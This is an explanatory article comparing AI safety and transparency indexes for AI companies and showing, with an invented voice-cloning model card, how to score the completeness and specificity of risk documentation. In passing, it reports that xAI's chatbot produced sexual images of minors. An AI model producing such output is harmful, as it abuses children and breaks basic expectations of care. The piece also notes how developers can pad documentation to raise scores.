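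The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety more broadly. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. The index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The indicators cover what companies publish, as well as safety benchmark results, lawsuits over deaths, military contracts, and protection for whistleblowers.

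Seven outside experts gave letter grades for the domains in their own fields and could weight each indicator as they saw fit. Using a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), the institute averaged the grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. The table compares the results with those from Stanford, which published individual scores for some companies and group averages for others.

| Company | Transparency index, December 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) |
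|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Middle group, average 36 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Middle group | 2.28 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | Middle group | 2.01 |
| Meta | Middle group | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Not scored | 0.88 |
| Alibaba or Alibaba Cloud | 26 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Bottom group, average 15 | 0.33 |

The numerical scores are safer to quote than the letter grades. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text. A C+ starts at 2.3, which is 0.02 above OpenAI's score.

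### Why the rankings differ

DeepSeek scored more than twice as high as xAI for transparency but lower for safety. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, and Stanford CRFM found that companies with open weights did better on average in all three parts of the transparency index. xAI scored zero for basic information about its model. In the safety index, xAI gained points for having a published safety framework and some tests for dangerous capabilities, while DeepSeek had no framework. DeepSeek did better on current harms, where reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of minors.

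Both companies still received an F overall, and the 0.18 gap may mean little. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed on the order or one or two grades decided it.

OpenAI and Google also ranked in opposite order in the two indexes. Among the six companies in all three editions of the transparency index, OpenAI came fifth in 2025, behind Google. In the safety index, OpenAI finished ahead of Google DeepMind, and reviewers praised the breadth of its risk tests and its use of outside testers. OpenAI had also published a whistleblower policy. Many of the transparency index's points depend on training data or computing power, which have little to do with these matters.

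The largest disagreement is over xAI, which scored about 80% in the Atlas and 14 out of 100 in Wan and colleagues' transparency index in the same month. The Atlas gives 45 of its 100 points to critical risks and safety evaluation. Its researchers describe xAI's card for Grok 4.1 as concentrating on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risks, so the weights probably favoured xAI. The transparency index gives much more weight to information about the company's resources and customers.

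Scores also depend on how much a company cooperates. Wan and colleagues asked companies to prepare their own transparency reports, and those that did scored considerably higher. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, compared with 74% the year before. The researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. In the safety index, answering the institute's survey is one of the indicators.

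A company's ranking can depend on which documents are scored. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta's safety framework slightly above Google DeepMind's, while the safety index has Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to scoring only the written commitments in frameworks. Other indexes also give credit for research and model cards. Meta's framework had more explicit threat scenarios, while Google DeepMind's used more discretionary wording.

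Many readers have the narrower question of whether one model's risk section covers the right misuses in enough detail to be useful. A small assessment with two numbers can measure this, which none of these scores was designed to do.

### A two-part score for the voice-cloning card

Suppose an assessor scores the voice-cloning model's card, which is invented for this example, against a list of ten misuse categories drawn from past incidents and an external review. The assessor marks a category as addressed if the card's risk section mentions it at all, but a ban in the licence doesn't count. An entry also passes the specificity test if it has all five elements, from actor to safeguard.

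| Misuse category | What the card contains | Addressed | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voicemails in a director's voice | Listening test, watermark's limits, advice on payments | Yes | Yes |
| Calls that imitate a relative | Test with relatives, watermark's limits, advice to call back | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong dosages in a clinic's recordings | Error rate on drug names, advice on who should check | Yes | Yes |
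| Getting past a bank's voice login | "May defeat voice authentication" | Yes | No |
| Fake remarks by politicians | "Could spread disinformation" | Yes | No |
| Sexual audio of real people | "Could cause distress" | Yes | No |
| Threats and harassment | "Could enable harassment" | Yes | No |
| False evidence in court | "Recordings may not be authentic" | Yes | No |
| Copying performers without consent | "Respect the rights of others" | Yes | No |
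| Fake recordings of colleagues | Nothing | No | No |

The two scores are:

Completeness = categories addressed ÷ all categories = 9 ÷ 10 = 90%

Usable coverage = categories with a specific entry ÷ all categories = 3 ÷ 10 = 30%

Usable coverage is a share of all ten categories, so a developer can't raise it by deleting vague entries. If the assessor divided by the card's nine entries instead, the score would be 33%, and deleting the six vague ones would raise it to 100%. The card's coverage (90%) and usable coverage (30%) average 60%, the same as for a card that addressed six categories and described all six well, though that second card would be much more useful to a bank or a voice actor.

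A second person should rate the card separately. Suppose both raters find three specific entries among the nine, but agree on only two of them. Each then has one that the other rejected, and they agree that the remaining five are vague. Their totals are identical, although they disagree about two entries. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

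The raters agree on seven of the nine entries. If each picked three at random, they would agree on five on average, so kappa is (7/9 − 5/9) ÷ (1 − 5/9), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues reported kappas between 0.87 and 0.90 for two reviewers who sorted 730 recommendations from research papers, in the categories that allowed only one label.

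A kappa of 0.5 suggests that the specificity test needs clearer wording. The raters might disagree, for instance, about whether a recorded incident with another company's model counts as evidence. They can discuss the two disputed entries and settle on usable coverage of 30%, but they should also report that it would be 20% if both entries failed and 40% if both passed.

The result also depends on the list of categories. If the assessor combined the director's voicemails and the relatives' calls into a single category of fraud, the card would address eight of nine categories (89%) and have specific entries for two (22%), though the card itself would be no worse. Two cards are comparable only if the assessor uses the same list for both, and the list should be public.

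Equal weights also hide the card's poor coverage of sexual audio, which may be the most serious misuse on the list but gets only one vague line. The assessor could give that misuse more weight, but readers would probably learn more from a sentence under the score: "The card has no usable entry on sexual audio, which we ranked as the most serious misuse."

### What a good score can hide

Scores based on documents reward disclosure rather than safety. A second voice service could have a consent check and a developer that never releases the weights, but if its card has only one line on misuse, its usable coverage is zero. The first developer scores 30%, partly because it describes so well how its watermark fails on telephone calls, but the second product could be much safer.

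Stelling and colleagues note that, in their scoring, a company with strong internal practices and few published details may rank below one with weaker practices and clearer documents. They rate whether a framework describes a process, so a company could get full marks for setting a capability threshold that is far too high. They also point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

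A low score still matters to readers. A bank that knows nothing about the second service's consent check can't take it into account, and would be right to ask for more information. The score is misleading only when someone treats it as a measure of how dangerous the product is.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues describe a related risk, "safetywashing", in which developers present a high completeness score as evidence of good testing. Completeness shows only that the documentation is adequate, not that the evaluation was rigorous. Reuel and colleagues therefore give no letter grades, pass marks or rankings, though they accept that they can't fully prevent this misreading.

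In one of their examples, the documentation for MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, filled 26 of 28 fields. But 98% of the 5,079 published results on the test lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to repeat them. Two organisations reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for the same Llama 3.2 model.

Developers can also tailor a document to raise its score. The easiest way to raise the voice-cloning card's score is to add "colleagues may misuse recordings", which increases completeness from 90% to 100% without helping anyone. Raising usable coverage is harder because it requires evidence, though a dishonest developer could invent some.

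The Atlas researchers accept that companies may concentrate on the sections worth the most points. They argue that their system limits this because superficial text scores lower, three models score the quality of each answer, and readers can compare companies over time. These measures should discourage empty headings but do much less to prevent false detail, because the models score what a developer has written and have no access to the system itself.

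For the same reason, readers can learn little about a document's accuracy from its score. For example, Anthropic's correction of the risk rating in its June 2026 system card would not have affected a completeness score. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

An assessor with access to the model can improve the assessment by testing a few of the card's claims. For the voice-cloning card, the assessor could test the watermark on telephone calls. The assessor should pick the claims at random, or include those that would do the most harm if false, and publish the results beside the two scores. A card with 30% usable coverage and three confirmed claims may deserve more trust than a card with 80% usable coverage and one that failed testing.

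Even so, being scored can lead companies to publish more. After researchers began asking companies for reports for the 2024 transparency index, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. Some of that information was probably easy to release and had never been requested. Participation fell in 2025, which suggests that a published ranking alone won't keep companies disclosing more.

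### Length as a measure

Length is a poor measure of a document's quality, even though pages are quick to count and raters will agree on the number. Only extreme brevity is a fair warning sign, because a two-sentence model card can't contain a full analysis of ten misuses.

If the developer of the voice-cloning model pasted a long acceptable-use policy into the risk section, the section might double in length and both scores would stay the same. Automatically generated cards can run to thousands of words and still be less accurate than shorter ones that people wrote. Stelling and colleagues chose not to score model cards and research papers, partly because companies publish such different amounts that scoring them could have favoured larger companies.

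Dividing the number of specific entries by the document's length doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one model card has three specific entries in 1,000 words and another has six in 4,000. The first card has twice as many entries per word, even though the second covers twice as many misuses. Someone who needs to know about one of the three extra misuses would prefer the longer card.

Critics of thin documentation have a strong case. *AI Transparency Atlas* describes cards with only brief paragraphs, and system cards that are too general for readers to act on. Reviewers for the safety index found gaps in xAI's risk assessment and less detail in Google DeepMind's model cards than in those of its closest rivals. Documentation also needs space to describe a test well enough for outsiders to check it.

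Very long documents can also be hard to use. Few purchasing managers will read all 100-plus pages of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed had little time to piece together technical results and wanted clear conclusions. Length can also make bad news easy to miss. Simula, for example, complained that Anthropic had put declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline.

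These criticisms are compatible, because a document can leave out some information and make the rest hard to find. Reuel and colleagues show a plain-language summary first and offer a research view of the same records with the settings and scoring rules. A model card can do the same with a one-page table of the most serious misuses, each linked to its full entry. The summary has to include the worst results, or it will mislead people who read nothing else.

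To record length, assessors should count the words in the risk sections, since page counts change with the layout and include material on other subjects. They should use the developer's current file and note its date. To find out whether a document is too long, they can ask five people who haven't seen it to use it to answer a practical question within ten minutes, such as whether the watermark survives a telephone call. If four people find the answer in a 150-page document, its length is not a serious problem, but if only one finds it in a 20-page document, the developer should move the answer to the front.
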